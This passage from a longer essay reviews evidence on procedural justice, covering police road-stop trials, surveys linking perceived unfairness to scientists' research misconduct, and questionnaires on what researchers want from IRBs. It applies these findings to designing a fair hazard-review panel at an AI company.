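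Drivers who got the script were 1.24 times as likely to report that their views on drink-driving had changed. They were also more satisfied with the police (Cohen's *d* = 0.18) and reported slightly more compliance (*d* = 0.07). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.07 means that a random driver from the scripted group would report more compliance than a random driver from the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

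All of these results come from questionnaires, which only about 13% of drivers returned. Drivers at a roadblock also have little opportunity to disobey, so the trial provides almost no evidence about evasion. Most results were good for the driver, since anyone who passed the test drove on. If process matters most when the result is bad, such a trial should find small effects, and courtesy might matter more to a researcher who has just lost six months. The script was also demanding to deliver. In the pilot, 300 scripted stops took an entire four-hour operation and exhausted the officers.

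A Scottish trial failed to reproduce the benefit. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, matched 20 road-policing units in pairs and assigned one of each pair to the new approach during a Christmas road-safety campaign. Officers thought a script would be too rigid, so they worked from a list of key messages. They also gave drivers a leaflet explaining the campaign. The units handed out 12,431 questionnaires over the whole trial and got back 816 (6.6%). Relative to the comparison areas, drivers became less satisfied and felt that officers had treated them less fairly, though these differences were statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. General trust in the police and perceived police legitimacy did not change significantly.

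The apparent harm may be a fluke, because it came mostly from an improvement in the comparison areas that the other areas did not share. The lack of benefit is easier to explain, because Scottish police are not allowed to breath-test drivers at random and their stops already involved a good deal of conversation. Many officers explained themselves and reassured drivers out of habit. At least 80% of drivers gave a favourable answer to each question about the encounter, which left little room for improvement. A checklist of courteous phrases may likewise add nothing for a hazard panel whose reviewers already talk to authors, but a panel that currently sends one-line refusals is more like the Queensland police before they were given the script.

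The most informative of the three trials also measured crime. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) selected 120 small, high-crime areas in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly assigned half the areas to officers with five days of training in procedural justice and half to officers with a half-day of training in ordinary tactics. The trial involved only 28 officers. Observers who did not know which training an officer had received joined officers on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions with the public.

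Officers who received the training scored higher overall for fair treatment (*d* = 0.39), were disrespectful less often (*d* = −0.51), and made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the other areas during the nine months of the trial, but calls from the public about crime did not fall significantly. Fewer arrests could by themselves reduce the number of crimes recorded, but recorded crime fell by more than average in Cambridge, where officers in both groups arrested few people.

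Residents' opinions changed less consistently. In the areas with trained officers, residents were less likely to believe that police harassed people (*d* = −0.47) or used too much force (*d* = −0.34). But their ratings of police fairness and legitimacy hardly differed from those in the other areas. In Tyler's model, fair treatment changes behaviour by increasing perceived legitimacy. Here behaviour seems to have improved without that increase, and Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the model.

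Tyler's model could still be right despite this. The trained officers did only about half of the policing in their areas, and untrained colleagues answered many of the emergency calls. The surveys also covered residents in general, many of whom may never have met a trained officer. Ines deals with her panel directly, so she would be more like a driver stopped by a trained officer than a neighbour who heard about the stop.

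### The dispute over causation

The trials bear on a wider argument about whether fair treatment makes people obey the law. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that researchers had mistaken a correlation for a cause. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner and colleagues, 2019) summarises two alternative explanations. One is the order that Gibson proposed, in which legitimacy comes first. The other is that people who obey the law may, for that reason, think the police fairer and more legitimate. Either would produce the same correlations even if fair treatment had no effect on whether people obey the law.

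Tyler (2015) argued that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation at least as effectively as fear of punishment. *The limits of procedural justice* accepts that perceived fairness is correlated with perceived legitimacy, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to treat people fairly make them substantially more cooperative, as reformers need to show. Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies outside policing already justified reform. A manager who wants to reform a hazard panel also needs evidence that fairer treatment increases cooperation. If trusting researchers simply judge reviewers more kindly, training the reviewers may not make researchers more candid.

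Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed newer studies and reached a similar conclusion about crime. They were particularly sceptical that courteous policing would reduce acts that are wrong in themselves, such as assault and theft. They still thought the police should treat people fairly, whether or not it reduced crime. Telep helped to design the three-city trial, and Tyler advised on its training programme. The fall in recorded crime in that trial is better evidence that fair policing can change behaviour than either side had in 2017, but it doesn't show that legitimacy was the reason.

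The objection may apply less strongly to hazard review. Most people have reasons not to commit assault that have nothing to do with the police, but a researcher's reasons for mentioning a second dataset may depend heavily on what she thinks of the panel. Leaving it out takes no effort and carries little risk. An effect of fair treatment is therefore more plausible here, but none of the police trials tested a comparable situation.

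In a thesis on procedural justice, Posch found that most of the causal evidence was consistent with the theory, and that different parts of legitimacy had different effects. Feeling a duty to obey affected whether people complied with the law, while believing that the police shared their values affected whether they were willing to cooperate. If the same is true of researchers, Ines may delete the recipe because she accepts the panel's right to decide, but she will volunteer the dataset only if she thinks the panel's members share her values. A panel of respected security researchers might then get more candour than an equally courteous panel of lawyers.

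### Scientists judging a colleague who cheated

Researchers can't ethically provoke scientists into misconduct, so they use vignettes, short stories that differ only in the detail under study. Pan, Chen and colleagues (*The Effects of Organizational Justice on Positive Organizational Behavior*, 2018) gave 747 employees one of four stories that varied the fairness of the procedure and the outcome separately, and asked how they or the person in the story would respond. Fairness had a larger effect on helpful behaviour than on harmful behaviour, and fair procedure explained more of the helpful behaviour than fair outcomes did. Volunteering an awkward fact is closer to helping than to refraining from harm, so this result is encouraging for hazard review. But the participants only imagined what they would do, and people probably overestimate their own generosity.

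The psychologist Patricia Keith-Spiegel applied the method to IRBs. According to the grant abstract on Grantome, she planned to ask social and behavioural scientists to judge an investigator who had behaved dishonestly after an IRB decision. She predicted that they would sympathise more with him and consider his misconduct less serious if the board had acted unjustly. She described the results in an interview for *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006). In every version of the story, the board rejected the investigator's study and he then committed misconduct. The versions differed in how fairly the board treated him and what kind of misconduct he committed. Readers who thought the board had treated him unfairly were much more sympathetic to him, though they still disagreed with what he did.

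Keith-Spiegel's account supports her prediction about sympathy but gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. It doesn't clearly support her prediction that readers would take the misconduct less seriously. The experiment also measured opinions of someone else's dishonesty, and scientists who sympathize with a colleague who deceived a board may be no more likely to deceive one themselves.

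In *The IRB paradox* (2005), Keith-Spiegel and her colleague Gerald Koocher had made the stronger claim that boards that treat investigators unjustly may provoke deceit that the boards will rarely detect. One of their examples was an investigator who thought his board's objections were petty. He submitted long protocols that he knew would bore its members, and distorted or left out anything they might object to. The vignette experiment can't establish how often unfair treatment causes such behaviour.

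Sympathy could still affect hazard review even if it made nobody more dishonest, because evasion often depends on other people's silence. Ines's co-authors know about the second dataset, and if they think the panel treated her badly, they may be less willing to mention it.

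## Surveys linking unfair treatment to research misbehaviour

In two large surveys, Brian Martinson of the HealthPartners research institute in Minneapolis, with Melissa Anderson, Lauren Crain and Raymond De Vries, asked American scientists about their own misconduct rather than a fictional colleague's. These surveys are the main evidence that scientists who feel unfairly treated break more rules.

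### How often scientists admit breaking rules

More than 3,200 scientists answered the first survey in 2002, and Martinson, Anderson and De Vries published the results in 2005. A third of the scientists admitted to at least one of ten kinds of misbehaviour in the previous three years. Bioethics Today's *Scientists Behaving Badly* reports that under 2% admitted to falsifying data, plagiarising or ignoring major rules on human participants. Nearly 8% admitted to circumventing rules they considered minor on human participants.

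That last figure measures the behaviour most like evading a hazard review. The scientists decided for themselves which rules were minor, and Ines could decide in the same way that her second dataset is a detail. The figure may understate how often people who deal with IRBs evade them, because many scientists never study human participants. If only half of the respondents studied them, the rate among that half would be nearly 16%.

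The most common admission, at 15.5%, was changing the design, methodology or results of a study under pressure from a funder. The American Society of Microbiology's *Scientists Behaving Badly* objected that changing a study's design is very different from changing its results. A scientist who agrees to a funder's request for a larger sample, for example, has done nothing wrong. The question's wording also makes it hard to compare aggrieved scientists with contented ones, because someone who resents a funder is more likely than a contented colleague to remember such a request as pressure and report it.

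### Injustice and insecure careers

In 2006 the four researchers used the same survey to test whether perceived injustice was associated with misbehaviour. They looked at procedural justice and at distributive justice, meaning whether scientists' rewards matched their efforts. They counted funders, grant reviewers and journal editors, as well as employers, as part of a scientist's working environment. Scientists who perceived more injustice of either kind reported more misbehaviour.

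The group-value model implies that unfairness should matter most to people whose standing is insecure. Martinson and his colleagues therefore expected injustice to be more strongly associated with misbehaviour among scientists whose professional identity it threatened, such as those early in their careers. They found a stronger association among researchers whose careers were at stake.

Job insecurity, rather than wounded identity, could explain the link between perceived unfairness and misbehaviour. A scientist with a year of funding left has more to gain from a doctored result than a professor with a permanent post, and may have more reason to think the system unfair. The finding may apply only weakly to AI companies, where a researcher who could easily get another job has less to fear from a hazard panel than a postdoc has from a grant committee. It would apply better to an intern on Ines's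 paper who needs the publication to be hired.

### Departments, universities and regulators

Hazard reviewers need to know whether unfair treatment by a review body itself contributes to misbehaviour. If researchers misbehave because their department denies them fair credit, a more considerate panel would change little. The second survey could help separate these sources of unfairness. According to the grant abstract on Grantome, its long-term aims included recommending remedies for whichever level of scientists' work environment showed the strongest link between injustice and misbehaviour.

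*The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (2010) reports a mail survey, conducted in 2006 and 2007, of a random sample of 5,000 biomedical and social science faculty at 50 leading American research universities. Martinson and his colleagues studied how fairly scientists felt treated by their department, their university and the relevant regulatory bodies. Scientists who thought their workplace was fair reported less misbehaviour and misconduct, and more "ideal" behaviour.

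In the researchers' model, unfair treatment produces negative feelings, which make misbehaviour more likely, while fair treatment works through positive feelings. Personal characteristics can alter this process, such as overcommitment, an excessive involvement in work that a person cannot let go of. Overcommitted scientists reported more negative feelings, and overcommitment combined with perceived unfairness was associated with more misbehaviour.

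If that holds in AI companies, the researchers who care most about their work pose the greatest risk to a review panel. Suppose Ines has worked every weekend for a year on her paper, while a colleague treats his as one task among several. The same curt refusal would be more likely to anger Ines, and she probably also knows more about how her work could be misused.

However, the study's stated conclusion is about fairness in the workplace as a whole and doesn't single out regulatory bodies, so it can't support the claim that an unfair review board causes misbehaviour in an otherwise fair university. Anyone who cites it to argue for better hearings before a hazard panel is assuming that the panel accounts for a substantial share of the effect.

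The assumption is more reasonable for a company's own panel than for a government regulator. Ines's panel reports to the same management that sets her pay and decides her promotion, and she may not distinguish much between the panel and management. Findings about the workplace may therefore be more relevant to an in-house panel than findings about IRBs. But they may suggest a remedy the panel doesn't control, such as fairer promotions.

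### The research climate survey

Better evidence on review boards could come from a questionnaire with separate questions about them. *Getting from Regulatory Compliance to Genuine Integrity* (Martinson, 2013) describes one, the Survey of Organizational Research Climate, which Martinson developed with Carol Thrush and others. Martinson argues that catching dishonest individuals is not enough to protect research if the conditions they work in stay harmful, just as treating lung tumours is not enough if workers go on breathing asbestos. The questionnaire is meant to identify those conditions. It has seven scales, covering matters such as relations between advisers and students, whether departments expect a reasonable amount of output, and the quality of the committees that oversee research on people and animals. One of the three questions on the committees is how respectful they are to researchers.

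The scales in *Development and validation of the Survey of Organizational Research Climate (SORC)* (2013) are reliable by the usual standards. Answers to questions on the same scale were consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was between 0.81 and 0.87), and people who took the survey twice gave similar answers (correlations of 0.72 to 0.83). The seven scales were related to five measures of organisational justice, but very unevenly, with regression coefficients from 0.13 to 0.95. This spread is useful for the question about regulators because it suggests that scientists judge different parts of their surroundings separately. If they had one good or bad opinion of everything around them, each scale should be related to each kind of justice about equally. However, the coefficients are unadjusted and do not measure conduct.

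NCPRE, the centre that now runs a 28-item version of the survey, says that the climate measures correlate with self-reported behaviour for both individuals and whole departments. The departmental result is more informative because one irritable scientist may both dislike the IRB and cut corners, whereas a department's average includes people of different temperaments. Careless people may still gather in badly run departments, and a general link between climate and behaviour doesn't show how much the committee scale contributes.

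Surveying researchers may improve matters if managers act on the answers. Martinson's model is a programme in American veterans' hospitals that showed surgeons how their results compared with those of others, after which complication and death rates fell. *Main outcomes of an RCT to pilot test reporting and feedback* reports a trial of a similar approach, using the climate survey at 41 Veterans Health Administration facilities. Researchers randomly chose which research leaders would only receive their survey results and which would also get help by telephone in understanding them. The trial can show whether the calls are worthwhile, but not whether unfairness causes misbehaviour, because nobody randomised how fairly the facilities treated their researchers.

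An AI company that copied the survey would have trouble keeping answers anonymous because it would have fewer respondents. Martinson recommends reporting results only for groups, to conceal who said what. That is easy in *Survey of organizational research climates in three research intensive, doctoral granting universities*, which had 11,455 respondents. But if six people at a company have had a paper delayed, the panel could probably guess which of them called it disrespectful, and the six would know they could be identified.

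### Scientists who deceived their boards

The most direct evidence about review boards is anecdotal. For *The IRB paradox*, Keith-Spiegel and Koocher gathered accounts from researchers who had deceived an IRB or broken its rules. Koocher described the method in *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006). The pair took names from a federal database of funded biomedical research and also wrote to psychologists. They sent more than 1,000 questionnaires, asked for anonymous replies, and got between 400 and 600 back. Some recipients telephoned to tell their stories. Koocher said the candour of the replies surprised them both.

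The misconduct ranged from starting work before the board had approved it to fraud. In the fraud case, which is the most troubling for hazard review, an investigator who felt mistreated appealed twice, lost both times, and then submitted a paper based on invented data. Murphy's work on defiance suggests that open challenge and evasion may be different in kind, but this investigator moved from one to the other, so an appeals process in which authors never win may only postpone evasion.

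Koocher allowed for "a few arrogant apples in the barrel" but thought most people become angry for understandable reasons: a board takes too long or doesn't respond, gives ambiguous feedback, or objects without a clear basis. A hazard panel with enough staff can answer promptly. The other two complaints are harder to avoid when the panel can't reveal which paragraph worries it.

Koocher himself once persuaded the board with evidence. He wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents, with their permission, whether they ever worried about dying. A physician on the board said that one couldn't ask children such things, and other members began to doubt the study too. Koocher's team pointed out that hundreds of young people elsewhere had answered the same question without ill effects, and the board let the study go ahead. Ines could not do this so easily. She could cite a recipe's publication history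 as evidence that it is harmless only if it had already been published many times, and then there would be little left to review.

These accounts show that some researchers deceive boards and blame the boards for it, but not how many do. People with a grievance have more reason to call, and nobody knows how many researchers felt equally wronged but behaved honestly. According to Keith-Spiegel in *Over regulating can put subjects at risk*, most of the incidents came from social and behavioural researchers, who may find IRB rules designed for medicine especially irritating.

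It is also unclear whether injustice was the cause, even in the cases they collected. After one of Koocher's talks, an IRB administrator told him she felt for investigators who supported dozens of staff and would have to lay people off if funding stopped. Someone in that position might deceive even a fair board. If so, the remedy is to reduce what researchers lose when a board refuses them, for example by counting a withheld result in Ines's favour when the company decides on promotions.

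Ordinary carelessness is probably far more common than such deceit. Michael Reisig and colleagues surveyed 242 faculty members at research-intensive universities about violations of IRB rules. The faculty rated failing to store data properly and failing to keep project records as the most common violations, according to Relias Media's *New Data on IRB Members’ Perceptions of Violations*. Either can happen without a grievance. In *Perceptions and Predictors of Questionable Research Practices in the Biological Sciences*, faculty estimated, on average, a 7% chance that they would fail to report a change of sample to the IRB and a 15% chance that they would overlook a collaborator's overbilling. A hazard panel that finds an omission should therefore not assume that the author was hiding something, particularly because a false accusation would give her a grievance.

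### How large the association is

The far larger literature on ordinary workplaces gives an idea of how strong such associations usually are. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) count over 1,600 articles on justice or fairness in industrial and organisational psychology between 1999 and 2010. Psychologists in this field study "counterproductive work behaviour", deliberate acts that harm an organisation or its members, such as theft.

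*Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* (Fernández-del-Río, Castro and Ramos-Villagrasa, 2022) cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The first found average correlations with counterproductive behaviour of −0.22 for procedural justice and −0.28 for distributive justice. The second found correlations between −0.20 and −0.25 for procedural and interactional justice, and weaker ones, between −0.07 and −0.17, for distributive justice. The two disagree about whether procedural or distributive justice is more strongly correlated with this behaviour, but their figures for procedural justice are close.

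A correlation of −0.22 is modest. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in perceived procedural justice account for about 5% of the variation in bad behaviour. If both measures follow bell curves, about 57% of employees who rate their employer's procedures below the median will behave worse than the median employee, compared with 43% of those who rate them above it. A manager could not identify the evaders from these ratings. But a single undisclosed hazard may do very great harm, so even a small reduction in evasion could be valuable to a hazard panel.

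These figures cover conduct such as theft and abuse of colleagues, averaged across many kinds of job. Scientists might react more strongly to unfair review because their names are on the work, or less strongly because falsifying a hazard form violates professional norms in a way that minor misconduct such as taking a long lunch does not.

### Why the association may not be causal

All the surveys rely on people to report their own misconduct. In *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research*, Fanelli (2009) pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data, while about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data. Several people can know of the same culprit, so the gap between these figures doesn't show how many respondents lied about their own conduct. Fanelli nonetheless considers the estimates conservative.

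In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022), Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues surveyed researchers in the Netherlands about misconduct. To make it safer to admit, they used a method in which chance determines some of the answers, so no single "yes" incriminates anyone. An estimated 4.3% of the 6,813 researchers who completed the survey had fabricated data within three years, a higher rate than in earlier surveys.

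Under-reporting distorts the comparison mainly when aggrieved and contented researchers do it at different rates. If 10% of each group have misled a board, but a quarter of the contented offenders admit it and half of the aggrieved ones do, the survey will show rates of 2.5% and 5%. Injustice will then seem to double misconduct when it has no effect. Such a difference in admission rates is plausible because a researcher who likes her institution has a reason to protect its reputation, while one who resents it may be glad to explain what it drove her to do. The bias could also run the other way if aggrieved researchers don't trust a promise of anonymity.

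Causation may also run the other way. People who have misled a board have a motive to think it unjust, and they may have been treated more brusquely because they attracted suspicion. The 2010 study modelled unfairness as leading to negative feelings and then to misbehaviour, but this doesn't rule out the reverse, since researchers choose the direction of causation in such models. Guilt could also make people miserable and resentful. The same applies to *Deviant Behavior in a Moderated-Mediation Framework of Incentives, Organizational Justice Perception*, which used similar models on a survey of 311 academics. Its conclusion that incentives may improve apparent performance more than the performance they were meant to encourage is plausible, but such a survey can't prove it. Asking researchers about fairness first and about their conduct a year later would help, though an old habit of evasion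 might still explain both answers.

Personality is a third possibility, and here there are numbers. Fernández-del-Río and colleagues surveyed 613 employees, recruited by university students, on four unpleasant traits, including Machiavellianism, a tendency to distrust and manipulate others. Machiavellian employees thought their employer's procedures less fair (a correlation of −0.24) and did more to harm the organisation (0.22). If this trait were the only link between perceived unfairness and harm, the correlation between those two would be the product:

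−0.24 × 0.22 ≈ −0.05

The actual correlation was −0.19, so Machiavellianism alone explains only about a quarter of it. Procedural justice still predicted harm to the organisation when the researchers controlled for all four traits, age, sex, time in the job and the other kinds of justice. These four traits are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the survey did not measure others that might matter, such as a general readiness to take offence.

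The same survey gives weak evidence that courtesy matters most with the least trustworthy people. Machiavellian employees did more harm to the organisation than others did if they thought their supervisors treated them badly or only moderately well, but not detectably more if they thought they were treated well. A hazard panel would welcome this result, but the researchers tested 24 such combinations of trait and justice and found three that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

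The strongest reason to think that unfairness causes some misconduct comes from Greenberg's study of theft by factory workers rather than from these surveys. The workers did not choose which explanation of the pay cut they heard, and the company counted missing tools instead of asking who took them. A similar test of hazard review would not be hard to design. A company could randomly assign papers to a panel that explains its decisions as fully as security allows or to one that sends only the decision. Independent testers could then search a sample of each author's next projects for hazards missing from the form.

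## Surveys of what researchers want from ethics committees

A company could ask its researchers what they want from a hazard panel before designing one. For two decades, universities and hospitals have asked researchers what they want from IRBs, often with the same questionnaire.

### What 886 scientists rated highest

Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher, who had collected accounts of scientists deceiving their boards, created the questionnaire. In a study published in 2006, they and Barbara Tabachnick had 886 American scientists rate 45 descriptions of an IRB. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Protecting Human Subjects* (2006), a newsletter, the scientists considered these seven the most important, in this order:

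1. It reviews protocols (detailed study plans) promptly.
2. Its members don't let personal biases affect their judgement.
3. It upholds participants' rights while also facilitating research.
4. It doesn't suppress sound, lawful research for fear of outside criticism.
5. Its members know IRB procedures and federal policy well.
6. It reviews protocols conscientiously and completely.
7. It views protecting participants as its primary function.

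Having more than one member of the public on the board ranked last. Only 38% of the scientists were satisfied with their own board. Those who had served on an IRB gave much the same answers as those who hadn't, so ignorance of how boards work doesn't fully explain the discontent.

In *Over regulating can put subjects at risk*, Keith-Spiegel said that qualities associated with organisational justice topped the list of what researchers want from ethics committees, above protecting participants. This is only partly true, because speed came first, and speed is not among Leventhal's six criteria of fair procedure. A researcher with a conference three weeks away would want a fast panel even if she cared nothing for fairness.

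The seventh-place ranking also doesn't show that scientists care little about participants. The third and sixth descriptions also concern protection, at least in part. The seventh included a note that someone else should have settled a study's scientific merit before it reached the board, so a scientist could have rated it low because they disagreed about who should judge merit. The scientists were also rating how much each feature would help them do their best work, not how much it mattered morally.

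### Eight themes and two ratings

The questionnaire that came out of this study is the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool. It groups the 45 descriptions into eight themes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cultural validation of the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool*, divide them as follows in the Chinese version:

| Theme | Descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | 7 | Reviews protocols promptly |
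| Interactional justice | 5 | Treats investigators with respect |
| Absence of bias | 5 | Members with a conflict of interest abstain |
| Sensitivity to science | 5 | Doesn't suppress sound research to avoid criticism |
| Competence | 8 | Members know procedures and policy |
| Outreach | 4 | Offers advice while researchers are drafting protocols |
| Formal functioning, structure and composition | 7 | Keeps accurate records |
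| Upholding participants' rights | 4 | Views protecting participants as its primary function |

Respondents rate each description twice on a scale of 1 to 7, first for how important it would be in an ideal board and then for how well it fits their own board. The difference between the two ratings shows how far their board falls short of what they want.

Labude, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, used the tool in Singapore, where 71 people completed it. Prompt review again came first, with an average of 6.63 for the ideal board and 3.80 for the actual one:

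6.63 − 3.80 = 2.83

This was the largest gap of all. Some others were much smaller:

| The board… | Ideal | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| reviews protocols promptly | 6.63 | 3.80 | 2.83 |
| sees itself as an ally, not a hurdle | 6.40 | 3.76 | 2.64 |
| is open to reversing its decisions | 6.13 | 3.96 | 2.17 |
| fully explains changes and refusals | 6.43 | 4.84 | 1.59 |
| treats investigators with respect | 6.41 | 5.31 | 1.10 |
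| views protecting participants as its primary function | 6.39 | 5.79 | 0.60 |

These researchers found their boards fairly respectful but slow and hard to persuade to change a decision. A hazard panel with the same ratings would gain more from extra staff and a working appeal process than from courtesy training.

But researchers can't see much of what a board does. Of the 71 people who rated how important it is for members to arrive at meetings well prepared, 41 said they didn't know whether their own board's members did. About half didn't know whether members with a conflict of interest abstained. If a panel met in secret, Ines would mostly be rating its speed and its letters.

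The gaps were much smaller in China. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of IRBs in China*, surveyed 757 people, about half of them researchers and most of the rest board members or staff. Researchers gave the ideal board an average of 6.21 and their actual board 5.80, a gap of 0.41. Chinese boards may be better, but the recruitment method probably made them look better than they are. Invitations went to WeChat groups formed through conferences and training for ethics boards and researchers, and 84% of respondents had received ethics training within three years.

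The Chinese board employees rated protecting participants highest, at 6.58. The researchers' top five did not include it, but did include acting on scientific misconduct and acting promptly when an investigator violates the board's decisions. Researchers who want a gentler board may still want it to punish cheats, perhaps because cheating gives an advantage over colleagues who comply.

In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, protecting participants and respect for investigators both ranked near the top. *Exploring Researchers’ Perspectives on Institutional Review Boards Functions in Saudi Arabia* (2025) had 179 respondents, nearly all of them researchers or research coordinators. Protecting participants also had the smallest gap of the 45 items, at 0.51. The rank of protecting participants varies a good deal from place to place, but researchers in both Singapore and Saudi Arabia thought their boards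 did it comparatively well.

### How boards try to win researchers over

The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman studied the relationship from the committees' side, interviewing 46 chairs, administrators and members of American IRBs at 34 of the 60 institutions he contacted. Many knew that researchers saw them as obstructive, but they differed widely in how much this troubled them and what they did about it.

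Some boards kept their reviewers anonymous, often for good reason. One interviewee described a scientist new to the board who was appalled by a colleague's badly planned protocol but wouldn't raise it with him outside the meeting. A junior reviewer at Ines's company might be just as reluctant to raise concerns with the head of a research team about their paper. Another chair, by contrast, had removed 12 long-serving members, most of whom did not want to talk to investigators before meetings.

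Meeting researchers in person also changed how boards behaved. One chair said members found it easy to be blunt about a stranger's protocol, but softened their remarks once they had met the person, even if the decision stayed the same. Another board ran clinics where researchers could discuss a study with a few members before submitting it. The interviewee thought the clinics produced better protocols and showed researchers how the board reasoned. A clinic would suit hazard review well, because Ines could find out before writing her paper which details were likely to alarm the panel, and could mention the second dataset informally.

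Openness takes time. One chair was paid for 20% of his working hours but estimated that he spent 35–40% on the job because he was tired of hearing that the board was a roadblock. Openness can also become public relations. When investigators claimed to have delivered paperwork that one administrator knew they hadn't, she would apologise for losing it and ask for another copy. This avoided a quarrel about a missing form, but a hazard panel that handled missing disclosures this way would teach authors that omissions have no consequences.

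Klitzman did not interview the researchers these boards dealt with, so his interviews can't establish whether researchers preferred the open boards or told them more of the truth. The interviews mainly describe a range of practices that others could test.

### From wants to design

Managers have used the questionnaire to decide what to fix. Hall, Feske and colleagues adapted 27 of its statements in *Prioritizing initiatives for institutional review board (IRB) quality improvement* to find out what members and investigators at ten Veterans Affairs boards considered most urgent. Labude and colleagues borrowed their method of sorting the statements by importance and performance. Under this method, a feature deserves attention first if its ideal rating and the gap between its ideal and actual ratings are both above average.

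Splitting items into high and low importance at the overall average works badly when people rate nearly everything as essential. In Singapore, 33 of the 45 ideal averages were above 6 out of 7. Willingness to reverse decisions scored 6.13, just below the overall average of about 6.17, so it was classed as "low importance" despite its gap of 2.17. A company that followed the method mechanically would put off creating a proper appeal process because of a difference of about 0.04 points.

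The rankings are uncertain for the same reason. Protecting participants came 17th in Singapore, but its score was only 0.24 below that of prompt review, which came first. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. It is about 0.10 for prompt review and 0.12 for protecting participants. The difference between their scores could easily be due to chance, although an exact test would need the individual answers because the same people rated both.

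The statistics that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021 as evidence of reliability also suggest that respondents barely distinguished among the 45 descriptions. Cronbach's alpha was 0.989 for the ideal ratings. For 45 items with an average correlation of *r* between them, alpha is approximately:

45*r* ÷ (1 + 44*r*)

An alpha of 0.989 implies an average correlation of about 0.67 between ratings of different features. People who rated one feature highly, such as respect, tended to rate others highly, such as record-keeping and the protection of participants. In the later Chinese survey, researchers' average ratings for an ideal committee fell between 6.13 and 6.26 on all eight themes.

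The American scientists' ratings varied more between items, at least at the bottom of the scale. Their averages ranged from 6.43 for prompt review to 2.68 for having more than one public member, but the top five were within 0.42 points of each other. Making researchers choose between items would be more informative. Ines might rate both speed and explanation at 7, but a company needs to know whether she would wait another two weeks for a full account of the panel's reasons.

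What researchers say they want may not predict what they do, even when a survey measures it well. Keith-Spiegel thought disrespect was the main thing that made researchers angry enough to circumvent a board. Yet treating investigators with respect was not among the 12 features that scientists in her survey rated highest. People may take respect for granted until someone withholds it. Researchers in Singapore gave an average rating of 6.39 to being invited to present their position when a question arises, but several of Klitzman's interviewees complained that researchers often didn't come to meetings when invited. These were different people in different countries, but the laboratory finding that people value an opportunity to speak even if they don't use it would explain both results.

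A few surveys in single disciplines have asked about conduct as well as opinion. Tartaro and Levy (2015), in *IRB Requirements and Review Processes*, surveyed members of an American association of criminal justice scholars, reusing some questions from Liddle and Brazelton's earlier study of psychologists. In both disciplines, researchers who were more satisfied with their board were less likely to report breaking its rules. Among the criminal justice scholars, this held even after Tartaro and Levy accounted for how much research each person did. However, nearly all of these scholars said they followed the seven practices the survey asked about, so the finding is based on few admitted infractions. As with the larger surveys of misconduct, it may also arise because some people tend both to resent boards and to ignore them.

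In the 2006 survey, one researcher confided that the board was so picky that he or she left some of the planned work out of the protocols. A panel should care about researchers' satisfaction because dissatisfied researchers may withhold work from review. It is unclear from the comment whether the board's demands were unreasonable, though, and a board could satisfy this researcher by dropping requirements that it ought to keep or even strengthen.

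What researchers want is also an unreliable guide because review protects other people. Their low rating for public members shows this most clearly. In Singapore, having more than one lay member was the only feature on which the actual board scored higher than the ideal one (4.83 against 4.51). A hazard panel designed to suit researchers would probably include no plant operators. The low rating may mean only that researchers think one outsider is enough, but that would not show that one outsider protects the public adequately.

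### The missing measure of protection

A company could weigh researchers' satisfaction against safety if it could measure both, but there was no agreed way to measure safety for IRBs. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies that evaluated ethics review. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none of them defined those terms in a measurable way. None of the 198 was a controlled trial of review procedures. Of the 92 papers that used surveys, 63 surveyed board members, 28 surveyed researchers and only 4 surveyed research participants.

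Nicholls and colleagues also found several tools for assessing boards, but only the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool, which measures what researchers think of boards, had a replication study. So no measure of whether boards protect participants had been tested as much.

The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch (2024) points out that the burdens of review are much easier to count than the harms it prevents. A board may not be responsible for an avoidable injury to a participant, or for the absence of injuries. Boards can easily count the days they take to reach a decision, but AEREO's *Effectiveness vs Efficiency*, from a research consortium that Fernandez Lynch co-chairs, warns that speed is not evidence of protection. Board directors may also overlook this distinction. In an interview study described in Relias Media's *Participant Protection Is IRBs' Mission but Difficult to Measure*, directors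 asked about the core elements of a good board named neither participant protection nor thoughtful review.

In 2023 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, recommended that the health department examine and adopt ways to measure how effective review boards are, and the department agreed. GAO had found that the two responsible federal agencies had not assessed effectiveness, largely because they had not worked out how to do it (quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*). In October 2023 the department's advisory committee, SACHRP, called for common definitions, new tools and grants to develop better methods.

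None of this had produced an accepted measure by March 2025, according to *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies*. A more recent set of policy proposals from the American funder Arnold Ventures, *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, still urges regulators to develop ways to assess boards' performance.

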